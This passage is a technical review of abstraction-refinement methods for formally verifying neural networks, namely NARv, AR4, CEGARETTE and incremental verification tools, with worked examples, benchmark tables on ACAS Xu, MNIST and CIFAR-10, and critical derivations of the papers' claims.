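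The output is always 1. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, simple bound propagation gives $g$ an upper bound of 2. Merging $h_1$ and $h_2$ produces the neuron $\text{ReLU}(x + 1)$ with an outgoing weight of 2, so $g$ becomes $2x + 2$ and can reach 4, which violates the bound. If we freeze $g$ at 2 anyway, the output at $x = 1$ drops from 4 to 2, so freezing doesn't over-approximate the merged network.

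The final network is still sound, because its output of 2 is above the original's 1. We could have reached the same network by freezing $g$ before changing the $h$ neurons, when the limit of 2 was correct. Merging $h_1$ and $h_2$ afterwards changes nothing, since their outputs are no longer used.

Their reordering lemma covers the general case. Any sequence of merges and freezes gives the same network as one that does all the freezes first, from the last layer back to the first, and then the merges in their original order. In the rearranged sequence, the layers before each freeze are still intact, so the limits hold and every step over-approximates the network before it. The rearrangement is only for the proof, and the tool can merge and freeze in any order.

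Freezing and merging can happen in either order because freezing is local. It sets a neuron's incoming weights to zero and changes its bias, but leaves its outgoing edges unchanged. A merge in the previous layer therefore only sums incoming weights that are already zero, and a merge in the next layer uses the same weights as it would without the freeze. Propagate is not local because it changes biases in the next layer, and merges there take the maximum or minimum of those biases. NARv therefore propagates the constants only once, just before it calls the solver.

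### Choosing what to remove

NARv estimates each neuron's value by the midpoint of its limits,

$$V(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{ub}(v) + \text{lb}(v)\big),$$

and picks the neuron with the smallest estimate, on the theory that it contributes least to the output. It then compares the loss from freezing that neuron with the loss from merging it into each other neuron of the same label in its layer, and takes the cheapest option.

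The loss from freezing is $|\bar b(v) - V(v)|$, which is simply half the distance between the two limits. The loss from merging $v$ and $v'$ into $t$ is

$$R(v, t)\,V(v) + R(v', t)\,V(v'), \qquad R(v, t) = \frac{\sum_p |\bar w(p, t) - w(p, v)|}{\sum_p |w(p, v)|}.$$

The ratio $R$ measures how much the merge changes the neuron's incoming weights relative to their size.

In the example with outputs 5, 15 and 7, $v_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $v_2$ between 0 and 6, so their estimates are 1 and 3. NARv picks $v_1$, and freezing it gives a loss of 1. Merging changes the weights of $v_1$ from $(1, -1)$ to $(4, -1)$, a relative change of 3/2, and those of $v_2$ from $(4, -3)$ to $(4, -1)$, a relative change of 2/7. The loss from merging is $\tfrac{3}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{7} \cdot 3 \approx 2.4$, so NARv freezes $v_1$, which is the better choice for proving an upper bound.

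Neither loss includes the outgoing weights, so a neuron with small values and a very large outgoing weight looks unimportant. The merging loss also leaves out the biases. If two neurons have the same incoming weights but biases of 0 and 10, their merging loss is zero, even though merging them adds 10 to the weighted sum of one of them.

NARv stops merging and freezing by the sample-input rule of CEGAR-NN's indicator-guided merging, flaw included.

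### Undoing a freeze

When a counterexample $x_0$ turns out to be spurious, NARv can split a merged neuron or recover a frozen one. It scores each available step with a profit function and undoes the one with the highest score. For a frozen neuron, the profit is the distance between its true value and the constant,

$$|v(x_0) - \bar b(v)|.$$

At $(1, 1)$, the frozen $v_1$ has a profit of $|1 - 2| = 1$.

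Freezing also adds a rule to the dependency graph, the graph that limits the order in which NARv can undo its steps. In the rearranged sequence, each step depends on every freeze that comes before it in the sequence and is in a later layer of the network. The freezes come first and run backwards through the network, so NARv can recover a frozen neuron only after undoing every merge and freeze in all the layers before it.

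The network with $h_1$, $h_2$ and $g$ shows what happens without the rule. After we merge the $h$ neurons and freeze $g$, the output is 2. Recovering $g$ while the $h$ neurons are still merged gives $2x + 2$, which is higher than 2 everywhere except at $x = 0$. The refined network still over-approximates the original, but it is looser than the one it replaces and could bring back counterexamples that an earlier round had removed. With the rule, NARv has to separate $h_1$ and $h_2$ first, which leaves the output at 2 because the frozen $g$ does not depend on them. Recovering $g$ then lowers the output to 1.

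This makes freezes in deep layers hard to undo. In an ACAS Xu network, recovering one frozen neuron in the sixth hidden layer requires undoing everything in the other five. NARv can recover frozen neurons in the first hidden layer at any time, because no hidden layers come before them.

### Does it beat the solver alone?

Liu and colleagues ran NARv with two solvers, Marabou and Planet, and compared it with each solver run directly on the original network. They computed the limits with ReluVal, an existing interval analysis tool. All the queries test robustness when each pixel can change by at most $\delta$.

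The experiments used two networks. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and was tested on 25 queries for each value of $\delta$. The other network, which classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, had six hidden layers of 100 neurons and was tested on 12 queries for each $\delta$. Each query had a time limit of 10 hours. To make the queries hard, the values of $\delta$ were set just below the points where the networks stop being robust (about 0.06 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10).

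The table gives the number of queries solved, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

| Network and δ | Marabou | NARv with Marabou | Planet | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 25 (60) | 25 (100) | 25 (366) | 25 (119) |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 22 (7,085) | 25 (972) | 25 (1,182) | 25 (260) |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 15 (17,063) | 25 (2,458) | 25 (1,143) | 25 (454) |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 7 (28,465) | 20 (8,057) | 25 (1,276) | 25 (586) |
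| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12 (8,824) | 12 (1,582) | 1 (34,642) | 8 (12,682) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 4 (28,516) | 8 (12,545) | 0 (36,000) | 7 (19,097) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 0 (36,000) | 7 (15,242) | 0 (36,000) | 3 (15,250) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 0 (36,000) | 7 (15,201) | 0 (36,000) | 3 (21,187) |

The headline reductions in verification time, 86.3% for Marabou and 78.0% for Planet, are the best cases in the table, and both come from the MNIST queries with $\delta = 0.03$.

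The averages evidently count an unsolved query as 36,000 seconds, the full time limit. At $\delta = 0.03$, three timeouts account for more than half of Marabou's total time. Marabou took about 69,000 seconds on the 22 queries it solved, while NARv took about 24,000 seconds on all 25. NARv therefore reduced the time on those 22 queries by at least 65%. The true reduction over all 25 could be above 86.3%, since the time Marabou would have needed for the other three is unknown.

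The gain can disappear on easy queries. At $\delta = 0.02$, Marabou alone took 60 seconds on average and NARv took 100. Liu and colleagues say NARv may not help when queries are very easy, and suggest trying a fast incomplete method first. With Planet, NARv was faster even at $\delta = 0.02$, but Planet took six times as long as Marabou on those queries, so there was more time to save.

The choice of solver mattered as much as the abstraction. On MNIST at $\delta = 0.05$, Planet alone solved all 25 queries in about 21 minutes on average, while NARv with Marabou solved 20 and averaged more than two hours. On CIFAR-10, Marabou alone did better than Planet alone, solving 16 of the 48 queries to Planet's 1. Adding NARv raised Marabou's total to 34 and Planet's to 21, which is the best evidence in the paper that shrinking a network can help solve hard queries.

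On the hardest CIFAR-10 queries, at $\delta = 0.003$, NARv with Marabou solved seven in about seven minutes each on average and timed out on five. The timeouts account for 180,000 of the roughly 182,900 seconds spent.

Two of the Planet results are inconsistent. Planet solved only 3 of 12 queries at each of $\delta = 0.003$ and 0.004, so the nine timeouts alone would bring the average to 27,000 seconds, but the printed averages are 15,250 and 21,187. Either the table contains an error or some runs stopped early without an answer, so the time savings in those two rows are unreliable.

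The first hidden layer can receive negative inputs, because a black pixel has the value 0 and subtracting $\delta$ makes it negative unless the query cuts the range off at 0. Planet solved all 100 MNIST queries without abstraction, so comparing its answers with NARv's would be a good check on merges in that layer. The paper gives only times and counts, not whether the answers agreed.

### How much faster than CEGAR-NN?

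For ACAS Xu, Liu and colleagues compared NARv with CEGAR-NN, using Marabou as the solver for both. They ran 900 robustness queries for each $\delta$, with a limit of one hour per query. They ran CEGAR-NN from both of its starting points, indicator-guided merging and merging to saturation. The table again shows the number of queries solved and the average time in seconds.

| δ | NARv | CEGAR-NN, indicator-guided | CEGAR-NN, saturation |
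|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 (50) | 892 (629) | 884 (1,373) |
| 0.02 | 881 (88) | 815 (1,185) | 731 (1,980) |
| 0.03 | 893 (105) | 497 (2,331) | 368 (2,836) |
| 0.04 | 886 (169) | 327 (2,742) | 233 (3,035) |

The claim that NARv is "11.6–26.6 times faster" comes from the row for $\delta = 0.01$, with one number for each version of CEGAR-NN. The calculation subtracts NARv's own time first, so by the usual measure NARv was 12.6 and 27.6 times as fast. The ratios for the other values of $\delta$ lie between these. At $\delta = 0.01$, however, indicator-guided CEGAR-NN solved four more queries than NARv. NARv's advantage in solved queries appears only in wider boxes, and at $\delta = 0.04$ it solved nearly four times as many as CEGAR-NN from saturation.

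Timeouts also distort these averages. NARv's 12 unsolved queries at $\delta = 0.01$ account for almost all of its 50-second average, and the 888 solved ones took about two seconds each.

When verification succeeded, NARv's final networks had 210 to 271 hidden neurons on average, 10% to 30% fewer than the original 300. CEGAR-NN's had 684 to 887. Liu and colleagues attribute CEGAR-NN's larger networks to its preprocessing, which quadruples the network and leaves too many neurons for merging to remove.

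CEGAR-NN did much worse in this comparison than in the tests by Elboher and colleagues, where it solved almost 90% of the queries in a much wider box, $\delta = 0.1$. The shorter time limit is unlikely to explain the difference, because CEGAR-NN solved nearly as many in their 2022 tests with a two-hour limit. Saturation was also the slower of the two starting points here, whereas it had been the faster one before.

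Different queries may explain the difference, as they may for *Tighter Abstract Queries*. Liu and colleagues say they use the same benchmark, but they describe proving that the classification stays the same, which is harder than proving the original runner-up query. The factors of 12.6 to 27.6 may therefore apply only to the harder property. The *NARv* code repository contains the benchmarks and experimental data, so readers can test this explanation.

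The ACAS Xu comparison does not include plain Marabou. At $\delta = 0.01$, CEGAR-NN took about ten minutes per solved query even in its faster version, whereas Katz and colleagues reported that the older solver Reluplex proved one point robust for the same $\delta$ in 6 seconds. If plain Marabou also handles most of these queries in seconds, much of NARv's lead over CEGAR-NN comes from avoiding a slowdown that doesn't occur when the original network is verified directly.

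### With a faster solver

A different group, Yuehao Liu, Yansong Dong and colleagues, tested NARv with another solver, Verinet, in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025). In their tests, Verinet averaged 6 seconds on the 186 ACAS Xu competition queries, compared with 147 for Marabou. They also used MNIST networks with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons, and 25 images for each $\delta$. The limit was 30 minutes per query.

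| Queries | Verinet | NARv with Verinet | CEGAR-NN with Verinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186) | 186 (6.2) | 186 (9.8) | 186 (83.8) |
| MNIST, 2 layers, δ = 0.02 | 25 (0.15) | 25 (2.9) | 25 (16.5) |
| MNIST, 2 layers, δ = 0.05 | 25 (1.5) | 25 (3.5) | 25 (37.6) |
| MNIST, 4 layers, δ = 0.02 | 24 (76) | 24 (82) | 24 (101) |
| MNIST, 4 layers, δ = 0.05 | 11 (1,024) | 13 (1,108) | 10 (1,356) |
| MNIST, 6 layers, δ = 0.02 | 21 (290) | 21 (350) | 21 (315) |
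| MNIST, 6 layers, δ = 0.05 | 10 (1,094) | 12 (987) | 10 (1,424) |

NARv was slower than Verinet alone on every row except the last. It solved 306 queries to Verinet's 302, and the four extra were all on the two deeper networks with $\delta = 0.05$. The total times were almost equal, at 65,152 seconds with NARv and 63,279 without. NARv was between 5 and 11 times as fast as CEGAR-NN on the easy queries, but only about 1.5 times as fast over the whole set.

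Liu, Dong and colleagues built a competing tool, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in NARv. They attribute its many refinements to its randomly chosen sample inputs, which can stop the merging and freezing at a poor point. They also criticise the dependency graph for limiting which steps the tool can undo. Another possible cause is the size of the abstract networks they report. With $\delta = 0.02$, NARv's first abstract network had an average of 1,132 neurons for the four-layer MNIST network and 1,684 for the six-layer one, while the originals have 1,024 and 1,536 hidden neurons. On average, then, Verinet's first call on those queries was on a network larger than the original.

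## Can the solver reuse its work after a refinement?

CEGAR-NN starts the solver from scratch after every refinement, even if the new network has only one more neuron than the old one. In a 2022 paper, Elboher and colleagues carry some of the solver's conclusions over to the next search. They call this residual reasoning, and their tool is AR4, short for "Abstraction-Refinement with Residual Reasoning for Reluplex".

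### Turning a failed branch into a clause

A branch of the search is a list of choices, such as "the first ReLU is inactive, the second and third are active". If the solver proves that no counterexample fits all the choices on the list, it abandons the branch. CEGAR-NN discards this conclusion when the search ends.

AR4 stores it as a clause. Let $r_i$ be true if ReLU $i$ is active. The branch above becomes

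$$r_1 \lor \neg r_2 \lor \neg r_3.$$

Every counterexample must satisfy this clause, because it has to differ from the failed branch in at least one choice. If a later search makes the first ReLU inactive and the second active, two parts of the clause are false, so the third must be true. The solver can then set the third ReLU to inactive without a case split. This step, called unit propagation, is standard in SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true.

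The clause comes from one network, $\bar N$, but the next search examines a refined network, $\bar N'$. If a counterexample for $\bar N'$ violates the clause, the solver may skip that counterexample and wrongly return UNSAT, and no later step in the loop would catch the mistake.

### When a clause carries over

Suppose the refinement undoes the most recent merge and replaces the merged neuron $v$ with its two parts, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The main theorem of Elboher and colleagues has two cases:

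- If $v$ is inc and the solver found no counterexample with $v$ active, then no counterexample for the refined network has both $v_1$ and $v_2$ active. The clause is $\neg r_1 \lor \neg r_2$.
- If $v$ is dec and the solver found no counterexample with $v$ inactive, then no counterexample for the refined network has both parts inactive. The clause is $r_1 \lor r_2$.

The solver may use the clause only where its current branch resembles the failed one closely enough. Three guard conditions define this:

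1. Both searches have made the same choices for the neurons in earlier layers and for the other neurons in the layer of $v$.
2. The choices for $v_1$ and $v_2$ match the choice for $v$. If $v$ was active in the failed branch, for example, the refined branch to be skipped is the one with both parts active.
3. In all later layers, the solver has set every inc neuron to active and every dec neuron to inactive.

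The guards don't affect which clauses AR4 stores, only when it may apply them.

### The example with threshold 14

Elboher and colleagues illustrate the theorem on the example in which they merge two pairs of neurons in the second hidden layer, which is also the last. The two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the unwanted behaviour is $y > 14$. The first merged neuron, $v$, is inc, and its parts are $v_1$ and $v_2$.

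The solver splits on $v$ and finds no counterexample with $v$ active. With $v$ inactive, it finds the input $(0, 1)$. The abstract network returns 16 on this input but the original network returns 9, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool splits $v$ back into $v_1$ and $v_2$ and stores $\neg r_1 \lor \neg r_2$. If the next search sets $v_1$ to active, the solver can immediately set $v_2$ to inactive.

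The guards are easy to meet here because the failed branch contains no other choices and $v$ is in the last hidden layer.

### The clause could be stronger

The merge rule supports a stronger conclusion than the theorem. The argument below is a derivation and does not come from the paper.

Let $s$ be the weighted sum entering the merged inc neuron, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sums entering its parts. The merge rule guarantees $s \ge s_1$ and $s \ge s_2$. If $v_1$ is active on some input, then $s \ge s_1 > 0$, so $v$ is active on that input too. The refined network's output is also never above the abstract network's. A counterexample for the refined network with $v_1$ active would therefore be a counterexample for the abstract network with $v$ active, and the solver has ruled those out. The same argument works for $v_2$. So if the failed branch contains only "$v$ active", every remaining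 counterexample has **both** parts inactive:

$$\neg r_1 \land \neg r_2.$$

| $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Stored clause | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | excluded | excluded |
| active | inactive | allowed | excluded |
| inactive | active | allowed | excluded |
| inactive | inactive | allowed | allowed |

With the stored clause, the solver may still have to split on one of the neurons, but the stronger version fixes the phases of both from the start. For a dec neuron, the inequalities reverse and both parts must be active.

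The paper already contains most of this argument. In the example, $v_1$ has the same incoming weights as $v$, and Elboher and colleagues' proof of the clause uses only the fact that $v_1$ is active. Their supporting lemma states that if the sum entering a merged inc neuron is negative, at least one of the parts also has a negative sum, but in fact both do. Both versions require the entering values to be non-negative, so neither is guaranteed to hold in the first hidden layer if the network's inputs can be negative.

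The difference grows as refinement continues. Each time AR4 splits a merged inc neuron, it replaces $\neg r$ with $\neg r_1 \lor \neg r_2$ in the stored clauses. If $v$ stood for ten neurons, the clause eventually has ten parts and rules out only one of their 1,024 phase combinations. The solver can then use the clause only after setting nine of the ten neurons to active, whereas the stronger version fixes the phases of all ten at once.

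It also shows that the refinement in the example removes no counterexamples. Every counterexample for the abstract network has $v$ inactive, so $v_1$ and $v_2$ are inactive there too. All three neurons contribute zero, so splitting $v$ leaves the output unchanged. The refined network still returns 16 at $(0, 1)$, so the second query must be SAT again. The whole error of 7 at that input comes from the other merge.

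More generally, once the solver has ruled out "$v$ active" for a merged inc neuron without making any other choices, splitting $v$ cannot remove any counterexample, and the tool should undo a different merge. AR4 would not detect this, because it always undoes the most recent merge, whatever the counterexample. Liu and colleagues' check would detect it, because it evaluates the refined network on the old counterexample before calling the solver. Dec neurons don't have this problem, because if the solver rules out "$v$ inactive", both parts are active in every remaining counterexample, and splitting $v$ can still lower the output.

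### Why the guards matter deeper in the search

Most failed branches contain several choices, so the conclusion about $v$ holds only when the other choices are also made. The solver can still reuse the conclusion if those choices are in earlier layers. Suppose the branch "$p$ inactive, $v$ active" fails, where $p$ is in an earlier layer. Undoing the merge doesn't change $p$, so $v_1$ and $v_2$ must both be inactive whenever $p$ is inactive.

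Later layers are different because refinement can lower the values of their inc neurons and raise those of their dec neurons. A later inc neuron that is active after the refinement was also active before, but one that is inactive afterwards may have been active before, so the input may belong to a branch that the solver never ruled out.

A small example (not from the paper) shows how this can produce a false proof. Let $0 \le x \le 1$ and

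$$v_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad v_2 = \text{ReLU}(3x), \quad v_3 = \text{ReLU}(x),$$
$$q = \text{ReLU}(v_1 + v_2 - 5), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(v_3), \quad y = q + h.$$

The unwanted behaviour is $y > 0.9$. Since $v_1 + v_2$ never exceeds 4, $q$ is always inactive and $y = x$, so every input above 0.9 is a real counterexample.

Merging $v_1$ and $v_2$ gives $\text{ReLU}(3x)$ with an outgoing weight of 2, so $q$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(6x - 5)$. In the branch where the merged neuron is active and $q$ is inactive, $x$ and $y$ are both at most 5/6, so the solver abandons the branch. With $q$ active, the solver may return $x = 0.85$, where the abstract output is $0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95$. The original network outputs 0.85 for this input, so the counterexample is spurious and the tool undoes the merge.

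If the solver now treated "$v_1$ active, $v_2$ active, $q$ inactive" as impossible too, it would skip the branch that contains all the real counterexamples and return UNSAT. The third guard prevents this because $q$ is an inactive inc neuron.

As printed, the third guard covers every neuron in the later layers. In the derivation, it is necessary only for neurons in the failed branch, since the others impose no constraint. If AR4's code follows the printed version, a clause about an early layer is almost useless, because the solver would have to fix nearly all the later neurons before applying it, when little is left to prune.

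The solver also cannot reuse a failed branch that ruled out "$v$ inactive" for an inc neuron $v$. The result does not carry over to inputs where both parts of $v$ are inactive, because $v$ itself may be active there. In the three-neuron network, the input $(1, 0.9)$ gave two neurons sums of −0.8 and −0.7, while their merged neuron had a sum of 0.2.

### Changes inside Reluplex

To use the clauses, Elboher and colleagues had to modify Reluplex, the algorithm at the core of Marabou. The modified version keeps three records: the stored clauses, the list of merges, and the choices on the current branch. It applies them as follows:

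- When the solver splits on a ReLU, it adds the choice to the current branch's record.
- When a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the branch has failed. The solver adds the corresponding clause to its store.
- When the solver has set one part of a split inc neuron to active, a clause rules out both being active and the guards hold, it sets the other part to inactive. The rule for dec neurons mirrors this.
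- After a spurious counterexample, the solver undoes the last merge, clears the record of the current branch and rewrites the clauses for the new neurons.

AR4 also merges neurons inside the solver, by combining two rows of the simplex table. It allows this only while the neurons' variables have no bounds, so all merging happens before the solver starts to tighten bounds. In the experiments, AR4 first merges neurons until no more can be merged, then tries the pruning rules after every case split and every failed branch.

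The drawback is that AR4 cannot treat the solver as a black box. It needs access to the solver's branches and has to fix phases during a search, so each new solver would need its own version of AR4.

Users also have to trust the guards, because an error in the code that checks them could produce a false UNSAT answer. One safeguard is to have the verifier output a proof that a separate program can check. Elboher, Isac and colleagues, in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, note that current proof-producing verifiers do not support reasoning by abstraction, and propose a framework that supports it.

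Splitting the input region instead of the neurons would avoid both the guards and the changes to the solver. This too is a derivation, not something AR4 does. If the abstract network satisfies $\bar N(x) \le c$ throughout a smaller box of inputs, the original does too, because its output is never higher. That box needs no further checking, whatever refinements follow. A tool could divide the input region into boxes, call an unmodified solver on each, and refine the network only for the boxes not yet verified. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so it would be a natural place to try this.

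### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues compared AR4 with CEGAR-NN on 1,080 queries, with a two-hour limit per query. The queries covered four safety properties and 20 robustness properties for each of the 45 networks.

| | AR4 | CEGAR-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, 900 robustness queries | 95 | 116 |
| Timeouts, 180 safety queries | 7 | 9 |
| Timeouts, total | 102 | 125 |
| Queries solved by this tool only | 28 | 5 |
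| Queries solved faster | 188 | 119 |
| Average search states visited | 5.634 | 7.178 |

AR4 had 18.4% fewer timeouts and visited 21.5% fewer search states. Its advantage came mostly from the robustness queries, where it was faster on 160 and slower on 95. On the safety queries, it was faster on 28 and slower on 24.

Two runs count as a tie if they finished within five seconds of each other. Both tools solved 950 of the queries, and roughly 70% of those were ties, so reusing the clauses made no noticeable difference for most queries. Elboher and colleagues do not report an average speed-up.

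Taken literally, the search-state figures mean the solver visited about six states per query, which is hard to reconcile with an average run of 885 seconds. The figures may be in thousands, which would leave the 21.5% reduction unchanged, or on a logarithmic scale, which would make the actual reduction much larger.

The extra code took an average of 82 seconds per run, or about 9% of the 885 seconds. This helps explain why AR4 was slower on 119 queries despite searching less. Elboher and colleagues plan to reduce this time with watched literals, a standard technique that lets a solver ignore a clause until one of two chosen parts becomes false. The stronger clauses might also help, since each clause checked would prune more.

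Residual reasoning improved on the plain merging loop in this setup, though other papers report very different timeout counts for CEGAR-NN. The experiment did not include plain Marabou, so it remains open whether the improved loop beats verifying the original network directly.

### Reuse between related queries on one network

More recent work on reuse mostly doesn't involve merging. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, also store failed branches as clauses in Marabou, but they keep the network fixed and change the query. They call a query a refinement of another if its input and output regions are subsets of the other's. Because the network is fixed, a given input puts each neuron in the same phase in both queries, so a branch that fails for the wider query also fails for the narrower one, and the clauses need no guards.

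Such sequences of queries are common. For example, a tool can run a binary search over $\delta$ to find how far an input can change before its classification does, and clauses from a larger $\delta$ remain valid for every smaller one. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Reusing clauses reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times, and increased the number of images solved from 160 to 185.

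They got a larger gain with input splitting. Their procedure tries a query for a few seconds and, if it times out, halves the input box along its widest side. It then reuses the clauses from the failed attempt on both halves. On 491 queries from the training of a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. In a third test, which looked for small sets of pixels that determine a traffic sign's classification, reusing clauses reduced the average set size only from 848.5 to 844.2.

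Their implementation passes the clauses to CaDiCaL, an existing SAT solver, which does the unit propagation. AR4 could do the same to reduce its overhead, but it would still have to check the guards.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) deals with queries that get wider. Its tool, FaVeX, looks for the pixels that matter to a classification by letting more and more of the others vary. A branch with no counterexample in one query may contain one in the next, so the clause learned from it may no longer be valid. FaVeX instead keeps the final subproblems of each search and starts the next search from them. It checks every subproblem again, so the reuse is sound without guards and saves only the work of choosing the splits.

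On networks with 100 ReLUs, this reuse cut the average time per image from 477 to 275 seconds for traffic signs and from 198 to 111 seconds for CIFAR-10. It gave no clear benefit on convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues think that with so many neurons, a split that helps one query is unlikely to help the next.

### Reuse between similar networks

AR4's problem is closer to re-verifying a network after someone has modified it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) present IVAN, a tool for this case. It reuses the search tree from the old network to decide which subproblems to examine in the new one. They report average speed-ups of 3.8× on ACAS Xu networks and 2.4× on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

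*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with a tool called Olive, which first visits the parts of the old tree most likely to contain a counterexample. They tested it on 1,445 queries over 15 networks, which were made by pruning or rounding the weights of five others. Olive did clearly better than IVAN on queries with a counterexample and about as well on those without one.

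| Work | What changes between searches | What the tool reuses | Merges neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR4 | one merge undone | failed branches, with guards | yes |
| Elsaleh and colleagues | narrower query | failed branches | no |
| De Palma and colleagues | wider query | final subproblems | no |
| IVAN and Olive | weights | search tree | no |

None of the later tools combines reuse with merging. Elsaleh and colleagues mention that future work could reuse abstractions, but do not try it.

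IVAN and Olive require the two networks to have the same structure. Refinement adds neurons, but we can give the abstract network the refined network's structure by splitting each merged neuron $v$ into $v_1$ and $v_2$. Both get $v$'s incoming weights and bias and keep their own outgoing weights, so together they contribute exactly what $v$ did. Undoing the merge then changes only weights, so a search tree for the abstract network could serve as a starting point for the refined one. Whether this would save time is an open question, because these tools assume that the weights change only slightly and a merge can change them a lot.

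## Can spurious counterexamples be prevented instead of repaired?

In the loops described so far, the solver spends time finding a spurious counterexample, and the tool then repairs the network that produced it. Two tools try to avoid this work. CEGARETTE changes the query so that fewer spurious inputs satisfy it. CLEVEREST still encounters spurious inputs, but it finds most of them with a fast heuristic search and reserves the solver for the proof.

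### Raising the threshold

Merging often lifts the whole output range, including its lowest point. Suppose the merged network's output exceeds the original's by at least $d$ on every allowed input. Then a real violation, $N(x) > c$, also gives

$$\bar N(x) \ge N(x) + d > c + d.$$

The solver can therefore look for $y > c + d$ in the merged network instead of $y > c$. An UNSAT answer still proves the property for the original network, and the solver can no longer return inputs on which $\bar N$ lies between $c$ and $c + d$. Cohen, Elboher, Barrett and Katz propose this method, called CEGARETTE, in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*. The name stands for "CEGAR Enhanced by TighTEning", where CEGAR is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

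Their example has one input between 20 and 21 and two hidden neurons:

$$N(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(10x) + 4\,\text{ReLU}(x).$$

The unwanted behaviour is $y > 800$. Both neurons are pos and inc, so they merge into $\bar N(x) = 7\,\text{ReLU}(10x)$. At $x = 20$ the merged network returns 1,400 but the original returns 680, so the counterexample is spurious. CEGAR-NN then undoes the only merge, so after one solver call it is back at the original network.

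CEGARETTE first computes bounds on the outputs of both networks. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, puts the original network's hidden neurons in [200, 210] and [20, 21] and its output between 680 and 714. The merged network's output lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so it exceeds the original's by at least $1{,}400 - 714 = 686$. CEGARETTE therefore raises the threshold from 800 to $800 + 686 = 1{,}486$. The merged network's output never reaches 1,486, so the solver returns UNSAT on the first call.

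In general, the tool computes

$$d = \max(0,\; l - u),$$

where $l$ is a lower bound on the merged network's output and $u$ an upper bound on the original's. It recomputes $d$ after every refinement. Once no merges are left, the two networks compute the same function, so $l$ cannot exceed $u$. The query is then the original one, and the loop terminates as it does in CEGAR-NN.

### Which queries can the formula decide?

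The formula uses $u$, which is already an upper bound on the output that the property is about. The following derivation is not from the paper.

If $d = 0$, the query is the same as CEGAR-NN's. If $d > 0$, then $d = l - u$, and there are two cases:

- If $u \le c$, the original's output never exceeds $c$, so the bound $u$ proves the property on its own. The tool needs neither the merged network nor the solver.
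- If $u > c$, the new threshold is $c + l - u$, which is below $l$. The merged network's output is at least $l$ everywhere, so every allowed input satisfies the tightened query. The solver has to answer SAT, and it may return any input at all.

The tool can therefore return UNSAT on a query it has tightened only if $u \le c$. This means that tightening, as implemented, can prove only properties that bounds on the original network already prove.

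The example fits this. The upper bound of 714 is below 800, so the property was settled before the tool computed anything about the merged network. Other thresholds show the remaining possibilities:

| $c$ | Does $y \le c$ hold? | Does $u = 714$ prove it? | Tightened threshold | Answer for the merged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | no | no | 1,386 | SAT for every allowed input |
| 720 | yes | yes | 1,406 | SAT, always spurious |
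| 800 | yes | yes | 1,486 | UNSAT |

In the middle row, the bound proves the property, but the tightened query still has spurious counterexamples because the merged network reaches 1,470. CEGARETTE would undo the merge and call the solver again. For this network, CEGARETTE needs $c \ge 784$ to finish in one call, while the bound needs only $c \ge 714$.

The printed procedure never compares $u$ with $c$. Adding that comparison would take almost no computation, and the tool would have to make it only once per query because $u$ depends only on the original network and the input region.

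### Bounding the difference directly

The weakness comes from the formula for $d$, and a better $d$ could avoid it. The inequality needs a lower bound on $\bar N(x) - N(x)$ at the same input $x$. The formula instead subtracts the original network's highest output, at $x = 21$, from the merged network's lowest, at $x = 20$. At the same input, the difference is $70x - 34x = 36x$, which is at least 720 on the allowed range, so we could have used $d = 720$ instead of 686.

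In this small example 720 is still worse than the plain upper bound. A joint bound becomes useful when the bounds on the original are loose for reasons that have nothing to do with merging. Take two inputs $x$ and $z$ between 0 and 1, and

$$N = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(1 - x) + \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(z + 1).$$

The first two terms always add up to 1, so $N = 2z + 2$, which never exceeds 4. Interval bounds don't account for the first two terms moving in opposite directions, so they give an upper bound of 5 and fail to prove $y \le 4$.

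Now merge only the last two neurons, which gives $2\,\text{ReLU}(z + 1)$. The merged network returns $2z + 3$, at most 5. Its interval lower bound is 2, so the formula gives $d = \max(0, 2 - 5) = 0$, and the solver finds a spurious counterexample. But the first two neurons are the same in both networks and cancel when we subtract. What remains is $\text{ReLU}(z+1) - \text{ReLU}(z)$, which is exactly 1. With $d = 1$ the threshold becomes 5 and the solver returns UNSAT. It has proved a property that the interval bounds could not, on a network with one neuron fewer. (A more precise bound method would settle this tiny network directly, since none of its neurons ever becomes inactive inside the box.)

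A constant $d$ can be no larger than the smallest difference between the original and merged networks anywhere in the box. For the three-neuron network with inputs between 0 and 1, the original and the fully merged network both return 0 at $(0, 1)$, so no positive $d$ is sound. On the smaller box with $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.1, all the neurons are active and the difference is $23x_1 + 13x_2$, which is at least 20.7. Tightening should therefore work best in narrow boxes, or after the tool has split the input region.

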